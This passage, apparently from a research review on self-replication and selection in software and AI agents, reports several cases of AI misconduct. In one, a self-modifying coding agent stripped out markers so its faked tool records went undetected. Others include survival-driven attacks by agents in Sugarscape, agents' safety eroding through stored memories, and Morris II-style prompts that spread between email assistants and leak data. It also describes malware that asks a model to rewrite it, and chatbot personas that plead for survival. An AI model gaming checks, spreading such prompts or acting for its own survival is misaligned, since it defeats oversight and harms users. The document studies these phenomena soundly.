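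Tests can go wrong in much the same way when people set the goal. GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software, gives more offspring to versions that pass more tests. In one experiment, a version deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to it and all competing versions. Harris proposed objective tasks to guard against human judges being deceived, but this case shows that such tasks can also fail badly.

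These cases don't show how often evasion happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions, so uneventful experiments were unlikely to be included.

### Copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. They treated each string as a program in a very simple language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round they paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and cut it in two again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers did not reward any behavior, and the system had no built-in step that copied programs.

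In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They seldom came from the random starting strings, since a takeover occurred in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds. When the researchers planted a copier they had written, it took over in 22% of runs of that length. Even a good copier can easily vanish while only one copy exists. Switching off random mutation made little difference, so the researchers concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

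Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs through random search. In *BFF* (2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues built a detector that recognises a copier before it spreads. The team, which includes two of the 2024 authors, then counted how many programs it had to test, on average, to find the first copier.

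| Method | Programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs that interact, as in the 2024 experiment | 5 million |
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

Random sampling produced copiers more slowly than interaction did when every byte value was equally likely, but much faster with a better mix of bytes. Sampling programs one at a time can produce a copier, but the copier has to interact with other programs to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the steps that join copied pieces of code into longer ones, copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

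Whether self-copying programs arise by themselves depends heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. No copier arose by itself in billions of executions, nor did one arise in a variant of SUBLEQ that allows a 25-byte copier. When the researchers planted a copier in either language, it often took over quickly. They suspect that the length of the shortest possible copier is a large part of why none arose, but not the only reason.

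*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) gave programs useful work to do in a world of this kind. The experiment started with about 524,000 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The programs were divided among 32 regions, each with its own formula to calculate. In the basic version, a program that calculated the formula correctly always got a turn to interact with another program, while one that failed had a 30% chance. A program that got a turn still had to copy itself using its own code.

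At first, the number of solved tasks fell as self-copying programs spread, because the earliest successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying and overwrote programs that could do the calculations. Later, copiers that needed only a few bytes replaced them, leaving room for calculations, and the number of solved tasks rose. The compact copiers also withstood mutations better, so they took over even when the researchers removed the reward, though more slowly.

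Rewarding useful programs did not protect them from useless ones that could copy themselves. The reward helped only once a single program could both do useful work and copy itself. This bears on the dispute over breeding AI systems, because people's preference for helpful systems might likewise have little effect on any that copied themselves without permission.

Cicala and colleagues also ran a version that penalised programs for the number of steps they took during the test. Programs evolved that followed one branch of their code in the test and another when they met a partner. Because the penalty applied only in the test, taking a separate branch there reduced it. This hid nothing from the researchers, but the programs' behaviour in the test was again a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

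### From eighty instructions to billions of weights

The programs in these simulations were much smaller and easier to copy than large trained models. Tierra's ancestor has 80 instructions of five bits each, or 400 bits in total. A 54-gigabyte model has about a billion times as many. Ray's laptop could run roughly forty generations of Tierra in an hour, and no copy needed its own machine.

Ray also designed Tierra's instructions so that a mutated program would have a reasonable chance of working. He thought ordinary machine code was too brittle for this and that computer viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve. He still kept his programs inside a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might be hard to eradicate.

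The finding that 80-instruction programs become parasites within ten generations is weak evidence about what a population of large models would do. Exact file copying produces almost no variation in the models' weights. Models also have abilities that these programs lacked. A language model may recognise a test from what it learned in training, so it could behave differently under test without ever having been selected for evasion.

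An agent's prompt is a closer match to Ray's programs than the agent's weights are, because a 1,200-word prompt is only about 140 times as large as the ancestor program in Tierra.

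## Evolution experiments with language-model agents

More recently, researchers have evolved the prompts and code of language-model agents while leaving the model itself unchanged. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki, 2023) describes an early population of this kind. Each member's "gene" was a written description of a personality, which a language model turned into a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperative and selfish personalities took turns spreading through the population. Suzuki chose the game and therefore what counted as success. Much in later experiments also depends on who set that criterion and how well it matched what they wanted.

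### Agents that rewrite their own code

Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that produces coding agents, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started the system with an archive of one agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed program picked a parent from the archive. The parent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its code to make a new agent. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks and joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score on the tasks and fell with the number of working children it already had, but it never reached zero, so weak agents could have descendants too.

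On SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the program used to score agents. On the full Polyglot test, it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. Part of the gain on the 50 tasks was probably luck, since selection on a small test favours agents that happened to do well on it.

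The model's weights never changed, so all the inherited improvement was in the code around it. That code also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored lower than their parents, much like the Avida lineages that got worse before they improved. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change held back every later version.

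Later systems change other parts of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive its whole branch of descendants is, a measure similar to Harris's lineage exponent. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives agents more control over which variants arise, but does not by itself let them decide which survive.

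### Breeding, and an agent that beat the check

The design supports Boudry's point that this is still breeding, in which people control selection by choosing the benchmarks. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, and they ran in a closed environment with time limits. Boudry compares the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria under antibiotics, a comparison he borrows from the chatbot Claude.

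Even when people control the selection criterion, they can get a result they did not want. In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the model from inventing records of tests it had not run. The harness added markers to the record of each real tool call, and the scoring program counted a call as faked if a marker appeared in the model's own text. After only two modifications in its lineage, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that added the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model still invented records, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. The highest score without cheating was 1.67 out of 2.

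This agent only partly meets Boudry's standard for Darwinian deception. Its offspring would inherit the changed code, and a higher score made the agent more likely to become a parent. But the change appeared in a single step, and Zhang and colleagues do not report it spreading over many generations.

The change also differs from the evasion that evolved in Avida, where mutations were random, because here a language model wrote each change to improve an agent. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they found this sort of cheating more often when the functions were visible. Some of the cheating therefore probably came from agents responding to what they knew about the test, and selection only determined whether the result was kept.

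### Survival behaviour in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Moving uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units of energy to reproduce. The prompt listed these rules and actions but gave no goal, and the experiment set no benchmark for the agents.

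In a run where food was plentiful and the researchers had switched off sharing and attacking, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. In a later run with all actions allowed and a limit of 60 agents, only some models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacked.

The most striking results came from trials that placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding one sentence that called the agent a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a sign that the model's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that GPT-4o was continuing a survival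 story and changed its behaviour when the story changed. The published percentages and averages are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that the route crossed a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed every time when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went in, though they got only about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because they died. Turning back is weak evidence of a survival drive. A dead agent can't deliver treasure, so an agent that cared only about the task might also have stopped to look for another way.

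Selection within the simulation cannot have produced any of this behaviour. All the agents in a run used the same model and the same standing instructions, so they had no inherited differences for selection to act on. In the two-agent trials, reproduction required 150 units and the pair had 40 between them, so there was never a second generation. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. On that account, natural selection shaped the tendency in people, and the models picked it up from text.

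*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) similarly calls a model's training data its "genetic memory". In its simulation, when agents had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9–14% of actions at moderate pressure. The attacks disappeared under a rule that let every agent survive but allowed only some to reproduce. Agents that already know how people behave can adjust to a new rule as soon as they read it, so a change in behaviour after a rule change does not show that anything has evolved.

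### Agents that become less safe with experience

Agents can also acquire tendencies from their own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls it "misevolution" when a self-improving agent changes in unintended and harmful ways. It examines agents that retrain their model, store memories, build tools or reorganise their workflow. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies memory in seven models whose weights stayed fixed.

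| Study | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Three rounds of coding memories, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refuses requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | 20 rounds of workflow changes, Qwen2.5-72B | Refuses requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memories of harmless web tasks, GPT-4o | Carries out harmful web tasks | 37% | 50% |
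| Zhao and colleagues | Memories of harmless web tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Carries out harmful web tasks | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memories of harmless household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Carries out harmful household tasks | 24.5% | 36.4% |

All seven models in the second study became less safe on all three of its tests, even though every stored memory came from a harmless task. Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts caused this by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, almost the same as before it had any memories, so the content of the memories was responsible. The memories described how to complete tasks and contained little about when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals made agents safer, but the agents also refused some harmless requests.

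Most of these changes, like the self-revision in Continual Harness, are closer to learning than to evolution, but the workflow result is an exception. A search program tried many ways of organising the agent's work, and Shao and colleagues kept the one that did best on coding problems. That workflow produced three answers and combined them, favouring detailed ones. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer could also be the most harmful. People had set a criterion that measured only coding, and safety declined as a side effect.

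An agent's memories can also reinforce themselves. In a simulated customer service job, an agent stayed safe for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. If an agent keeps notes that earn high ratings and writes more like them, the notes may be a kind of replicator, since their content affects how often they are copied. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests for this kind of feedback by storing each of an agent's answers as a new memory and adding biased ratings from simulated users. Its three rounds are enough to show whether one mistake encourages another, but too few to follow a trait over many generations.

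Small losses could add up if successors inherit them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation would remove about 40% after 50 generations. The measured declines were less steady. The refund agent failed suddenly. In Zhao and colleagues' main household experiment, harmful behaviour rose sharply and then levelled off, although safety kept falling in runs longer than 800 steps.

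Developers can also check each version before it replaces the last. *DoppelVet* (2026) follows agents through ten rounds of updating themselves. Without extra vetting, 47% of runs accepted a harmful update. Comparing each proposed version with the current one cut this to 0.9%, while still allowing about 90% of the safe updates. Shao and colleagues' simpler fixes helped less. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, well below the original 99.4%. Vetting looks promising, but ten rounds give selection little time to favour updates that can get past the check, as mutants eventually did in Ofria's experiment.

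### Telling a selected drive from an imitated one

A tendency that agents learned from human text can look the same in a single run as one that selection favours. The learned tendency is present in the first generation, while selection should make a heritable tendency more common over many generations. To tell them apart, an experiment needs a heritable trait, many generations, and a control population in which agents die and reproduce at random.

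The control is necessary because copying can change a trait without any selection (the transmission term in the Price equation). If a language model rewords each parent's prompt for its offspring, it may make every prompt a little more cautious, or a little more aggressive. In an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, cooperation increased over ten generations of agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but under that design, either selection or the rewording could have caused the increase.

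The Sugarscape study could be adapted in this way by giving each founder a differently worded prompt and having offspring inherit a reworded version of their parent's. After 50 generations, researchers would give agents from the population that had to survive and from the control population the same two-agent trial they had given the founders. Suppose, for illustration, that the founders attacked in 40% of trials. If both populations still attack in 40%, the tendency is imitated. If the rate rises to 70% only in the population that had to survive, selection has strengthened the tendency. If it rises to 70% in both, the rewording caused the increase. The trial has to stay the same because attack rates depend heavily on scarcity and wording. A further trial could test whether the agents still try to stay in operation when doing so no longer helps them or their task, as an evolved drive might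 lead them to do.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment with most of these features, though the task was arithmetic, not survival. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts, and lasted 25 rounds. Agents earned 100 units for every answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged 1 unit for each token (roughly a piece of a word) they produced. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts. In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and also chose the parents at random. The agents never learned the payment rules or received any feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

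| Population | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fined for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

In the first market, where wrong answers were costly, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points. It also rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection, apparently because rewording tended to make prompts more thorough. The control's rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was large enough that the researchers did not attribute the first market's higher token use to selection. The evidence for selection is stronger in the second market, where accuracy fell to 10% even though rewording, if anything, raised it. In eight of the ten runs there, every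 surviving agent descended from one founder.

The second market's charge on tokens unintentionally selected against accuracy, because agents that show their working produce more tokens and make fewer mistakes. The surviving prompts included instructions like "You are a silent calculator". Boudry could fairly call this breeding, since people had written the rule, but the rule selected only on cost. Pilgrim and colleagues note that bad answers are less likely to survive where customers check the work. A self-serving drive could spread in the same way if it accompanied a trait customers pay for, such as persistence.

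The experiment also covered few generations. The first market replaced fewer than 20 agents per run, less than one full turnover of the population, and the second replaced about 48. Prompts can adapt this quickly because one rewording can greatly change an agent's behaviour. But the results provide little evidence about drives that would need many small changes to develop.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested inheritance in the models themselves, using tiny models with at most about 1.2 million weights in a closed environment. Each model produced a text that served as both the instructions for building its successor and the successor's training data, like the description in von Neumann's machine. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring texts were exact copies. The rest had fatal errors, because almost any change to working code breaks it. When Hintze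 added text that had no effect on the program, one harmless error in that text passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring.

In longer experiments, the parts of the text under selection adapted while the rest drifted. Both went through the same copying process, so the unselected text serves as a control within a single lineage. Hintze also found that selection lowers mutation rates, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A language model could lower its own mutation rate to zero, so selection might lead to exact copying, which would end evolution.

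## Computer worms and self-spreading text

Self-copying software has spread outside laboratories since at least 1981, when a virus called Elk Cloner appeared on several electronic bulletin boards. A computer virus copies itself into other programs, while a worm runs on its own and moves across networks. Once either is loose, the only people deciding which copies survive are those trying to delete them. The record of worms and viruses is therefore a better guide to undirected copying than a closed simulation, which the researcher can always switch off.

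### Three worms

Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote the first worm to disrupt much of the internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) dates its start to the evening of 2 November 1988, when the network linked more than 60,000 computers. The worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (GAO, 1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. It clogged machines by copying itself repeatedly but did no permanent damage, and university experts removed it from most sites within two days. The report warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

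Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. It contained no code meant to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine failures. Many sites blocked the traffic within an hour, but by then almost all vulnerable machines had been infected.

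The Conficker worm was first detected in November 2008. By early 2009 a group of companies and researchers had mostly cut it off from its creators, but it kept spreading. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked it for nearly six years in 62 countries by logging infected machines' attempts to contact its creators. In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every eighteen months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

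Estimates of Conficker's size vary. Dark Reading (2012), a computer security news site, reported about 6.5 million infected machines when the group disabled the authors' network and 1.7 million at the end of 2011. Those figures fit poorly with a peak in late 2010, probably because the two counts used different methods.

### Why worms stop growing

A worm spreads only while R, the mean number of successors each copy leaves, is above 1. For a worm, R is roughly

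R = infections per day × days until repair × share of machines still vulnerable

Infections per day is the number of machines one copy would infect each day if every suitable machine were still open to infection. Suppose it is 0.2, or one new machine every five days.

| Days until repair | R with all machines vulnerable | R with half vulnerable | R with a quarter vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
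| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If owners take 20 days to clean their machines, the worm spreads quickly at first and stops growing when only a quarter of the machines are left to infect. New infections then balance repairs for a while, but repairs outnumber them as fewer machines remain to infect. If owners took four days, the number of infected machines would never grow.

A limited supply of network capacity and uninfected machines slowed the Slammer worm. Starting from one machine, it needed about sixteen doublings to reach 75,000, which would have taken less than two and a half minutes at its initial speed. It took longer because its copies congested the networks and increasingly tried machines that were already infected. Repairs didn't affect the spread because people need hours to respond. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but enough machines still lacked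 it for the worm to spread.

Conficker declined slowly largely because people were slow to patch and clean their computers. A third of machines still lacked the relevant patch in January 2009, months after Microsoft released it. Asghari and colleagues think the worm peaked when it ran out of vulnerable machines. It tended to peak sooner in countries where it had grown faster, and no arrest or new patch coincided with the start of the decline. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these made no visible difference. Conficker's persistence supports the prediction in Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994) that viruses would remain a problem for many years even if nobody wrote another one.

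The formula simplifies real outbreaks by treating all machines alike. Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models and found that quite different combinations of infection and repair rates fitted some countries' data equally well. A curve of total infections therefore can't show on its own why R changed.

### Why malware has not evolved by itself

Conficker shows no clear sign of having evolved on its own, although it seems to have had a good opportunity during more than five years on a huge number of machines, mostly beyond its creators' reach. Every variant that Asghari and colleagues describe came from those creators, the last in April 2009. A small mutation would not show up in the researchers' logs, but a variant that spread much better would probably have caused renewed growth, and the infection counts mostly decline.

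One reason is that worms copy themselves exactly. Slammer's code contained two mistakes that limited where each copy could look for new machines, and every new copy had the same mistakes. The other reason is that random changes to a working program nearly always break it. Spafford observed that a virus with a piece cut out would probably stop working, and that few viruses contain any spare code. This leaves little room for harmless mutations like the one that offspring inherited in Hintze's experiment.

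Some viruses change their code each time they copy themselves so that antivirus scanners will not recognise them. Spafford does not count this as evolution, because the code looks different but still does the same thing. He also mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that could combine into a new form, though the offspring usually could not reproduce.

He tested computer viruses against nine properties that researchers had proposed as marks of life. Viruses clearly store a description of themselves, and they grow in number, with infected systems roughly doubling each year at the time. They also interact with their surroundings and work on a variety of machines. But he concluded that they have no metabolism, since a computer uses about the same electricity whether or not a virus is running. He compared a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier and doubted that it really reproduces, because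 the computer does the copying, although by that test biological viruses would not reproduce either.

Spafford's point about evolution is stronger. He concluded that computer viruses did not evolve, because programmers were the only source of change in them. In the seven years after the Brain virus appeared in 1986, the number of known viruses rose to several thousand, and the newer ones were much better at hiding. One of them, DenZuk, searched for copies of Brain and overwrote them. DenZuk resembles the hyper-parasites in Tierra, except that those arose by mutation and a programmer wrote DenZuk.

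However, Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from. Programmers altered existing viruses, scanners removed the versions they recognised, and the remaining versions had successors. By that standard malware did evolve, but only as fast as people wrote new variants, and a lineage stopped improving when its authors abandoned it.

### Malware that can rewrite itself

Spafford thought a virus could conceivably evolve by itself, but he expected such a virus to be larger than the operating systems of the computers it infected, and so too large to run on enough of them. A language model is about as large as an operating system, or larger, and it can change what a program does without breaking it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with coding agents. But malware can send requests to a hosted model instead of carrying its own.

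In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team described PROMPTFLUX, an early experimental program designed to request new versions of its own code from a language model so that antivirus tools would not recognise it. Google judged that the program was still in development and saw no sign that it could break into a victim's network. The stated purpose of the changes was disguise, and Spafford did not count changes of that kind. Criminals who use a language model to write their next variant speed up human design, but a person still chooses what to release.

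A model that rewrites working code would remove the main obstacle that Spafford identified, but others would remain. Suppose each copy of a worm makes 1.5 successors, and rewriting breaks 40% of the successors it changes. If the worm rewrites all of them, each copy leaves an average of 0.9 working successors, and the worm dies out. If it rewrites one in ten, the average is 1.44, and the worm keeps spreading while still producing variants. A self-rewriting worm could therefore evolve, but only if it left enough of its successors unchanged or the model made few mistakes.

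Selection would also need time. A rare variant with a 5% advantage takes about 200 generations to dominate a population, but the Slammer worm ran out of machines to infect after about sixteen doublings. A worm that spreads this fast stops growing before weak selection can have much effect. A slower worm that reinfects cleaned machines gives selection more time, and a variant that survives clean-up has such a large advantage that it may dominate within a few generations.

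If a worm relies on a hosted model to rewrite itself, the company that runs the model can stop all the copies from changing by refusing their requests. Defenders never had this advantage with Conficker. A worm could avoid the problem by using an open-weight model, but most infected computers couldn't run a capable one. The copies could share a machine powerful enough to run it, but defenders would then have only one machine to find.

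### Prompts that spread between assistants

A message to a language model can affect what the model does next, including what it sends to others, so text can spread without any program attached. In 2024, the researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with email assistants in a test environment. Assistants that processed a certain message passed it on to other assistants, and some also disclosed personal data. They named the worm Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari reported that such prompts could spread through simulated groups of agents, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

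People wrote the prompts in both studies, which measured how far the prompts spread but not whether they changed. Still, prompts are better suited to evolution than computer worms are, because they usually keep working after a model rewords them. Some rewordings will make the text spread better or worse, and those changes carry over to the next reader.

The same formula for R applies. Suppose an agent sends messages to 20 others a day, 3% of recipients act on a self-spreading prompt, and the prompt stays in an agent's memory for one day. R is then 20 × 0.03 × 1, or 0.6, and the prompt dies out. If the prompt stays in memory for two days, R is 1.2. Giving agents longer memories could therefore start an epidemic even if no agent became easier to fool.

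Repair could be much quicker than it was for Conficker, whose victims each had to clean their own machine. If thousands of agents run on one hosted model, its developer can protect them all with one update. But until then, a prompt that works on one agent will probably work on most of the others.

### Personas that users spread

People may already have carried self-spreading text from one chatbot to another. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found a recurring pattern. A user comes to believe that a chatbot has "awakened" as a distinct persona, and then posts long texts that the persona wrote. Many of these texts discuss spirals in quasi-religious terms. Some are "seeds", short prompts intended to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others are "spores", which record a particular persona so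 that a user can restore it later, sometimes on a different company's model.

Lopez found almost no cases of this sort before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. The vast majority began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so if the pattern is a kind of epidemic, that model was vulnerable in the way an unpatched computer is vulnerable to a worm. Activity fell noticeably in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, though it restored the model within days after users protested.

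The most direct evidence that seeds work comes from Lopez, who tried a few and found that about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for, even on a newer model that users considered less receptive. But she judged the results herself and does not report how the same model responded to ordinary prompts about consciousness.

Her sample has larger problems. She could find only people who posted in public, which favors cases where a persona's text spread. She found few transcripts, so in most cases she could not see whether the user had started with a seed or what the chatbot had proposed. She also does not say how many personas descended from any one seed, so nobody can calculate R from her account.

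One of her own observations counts against descent. Users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken to be their private insights, so she thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. The model's training, rather than copying, would then explain why the texts are similar. A researcher could separate the two explanations by tracing unusual details in existing texts, such as an invented name. It would be inheritance if personas that came from a seed with that name produced new seeds that also contained it, and those seeds worked on other people's chatbots.

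*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* supplies some of the transcripts that Lopez lacked.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and such messages were much more common in longer conversations. Many of the participants came from a support group, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary users. The logs show that chatbots can make, at great length, the kind of claim found in Lopez's personas, but they don't show that the text passed from one user to another.

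Readers of Lopez's post disagreed about whether "parasite" was the right word. One argued that people who believe they are helping a sentient being have an ordinary reason to post its writings, and that calling this an infection is like describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them copy the Bible. Another replied that personas that claim to be sentient and to deserve rights will spread better whether or not the claims are true. These views are compatible, because people's reasons for passing texts on affect which texts become common.

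### Selection on text without a drive in the model

The later essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator in these cases is the pattern of text, and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona may express only goodwill while the text that produces it spreads aggressively and harms the people who pass it on. A persona's apparent distress might also help the text spread, if it moves readers to act.

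This could happen without any drive in the model. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 texts that describe its persona and 1,000 that also include a plea to keep the persona alive. On average, each plain text leads to 0.5 new copies and each text with a plea leads to 1.2, because readers respond to the plea. After ten rounds, about one plain text is left, along with about 6,200 that contain the plea. The model wrote both kinds equally often and its weights never changed, so the selection came entirely from readers choosing what to repost.

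Nearly all the surviving posts would plead for survival, so someone who saw only those posts would get a misleading impression of the model. Lopez's search has this weakness because she looked where successful texts accumulate. To learn whether the model itself tends to promote such texts, a researcher would have to sample its conversations before readers had chosen among them, and include some with no seed.

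Lopez doesn't rule out that some personas spread themselves deliberately, and she points out that the chatbot often seems to suggest the move to another model. But she thinks it more likely that most of the behaviour emerged without a plan. Posts alone can't show which is true, because a model that only imitates a character who wants to survive could write the same text.

*Persona Parasitology* makes predictions that could test the evolutionary account. Texts that depend on a long private relationship should become less harmful, because the user has to stay well enough to keep talking to the chatbot, while texts that spread through public posts can do more harm without dying out. Distinct strains should therefore appear. If developers try to suppress the texts, evasive versions should follow within months. According to the essay, personas that still look much alike in late 2026 would be evidence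 against strong selection. It also acknowledges that a small population with generations of days or weeks may not have had time to diverge, and that texts can mix too freely to form stable lineages.

Selected text could still change a model if developers trained on it. Lopez found that many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant to reach the training data of later models. If a developer trained the next model on the 6,200 pleading texts and the one plain text, it might learn to plead for its survival without a seed. That tendency, which began with readers' choices, would then be in the weights of every copy of the model. Lopez recommends that developers remove such material before training.

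## What people have selected for in deployed models

Boudry and Friederich argue that people are domesticating AI systems much as they domesticated dogs, by keeping the ones that behave well. Whether that is true depends on which systems people actually keep. Some of those choices are visible in public collections of models that anyone can copy and modify, and in companies' decisions to release, withdraw or replace a model.

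### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. People who upload a modified model can add a tag naming the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. One tree begins with an IBM language model that had eighteen direct descendants, of which five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. A few models on the site are nearly 40 generations away from the first model in their tree.

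A generation here is complete when someone modifies an existing model and uploads the result, which might take an afternoon or a year. People do all the selecting, since a model has descendants only if someone decides to build on it. The most widely used model need not have the most descendants. The most downloaded model on the site detects explicit images, while FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most direct descendants.

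Laufer and colleagues measured how alike related models are by comparing their labels (such as licence, language and task) and documentation, but not their weights. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. More surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random mutation would make sibling models less similar to each other than to their parent. If each child changes a random 15% of its parent's traits, it agrees with the parent on 85% of them, but two siblings agree on only about 72% (0.85 × 0.85, plus a few traits that happen to change the same way in both). If both children have the same changes, they agree with each other completely and with the parent on 85%. Siblings on Hugging Face are more similar to each other than to their parent, which suggests that people tend to change models in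 the same direction.

Fine-tuned models tend to list fewer languages than their parents and more often list only English. Their documentation is about half as long. The licence differs in 15% of parent–child pairs, usually becoming less restrictive. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include its terms, yet descendants of Gemma models often carry licences with no such requirement. Some uploaders are probably breaching licence terms, and Laufer and colleagues suspect that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement.

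Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to environmental pressure. But comparing parents with children measures the transmission term in the Price equation, not the selection term. It shows that uploaders relax licences when they copy models, but not whether models with relaxed licences have more descendants. Software may also explain part of the pattern. About 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, and siblings made with the same tool would share its default wording.

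The trees are good evidence that open models inherit traits and vary under human control, but weak evidence about docility, because a licence or a language label doesn't record whether a model obeys people or flatters them. The trees also leave out any descent that uploaders don't declare.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

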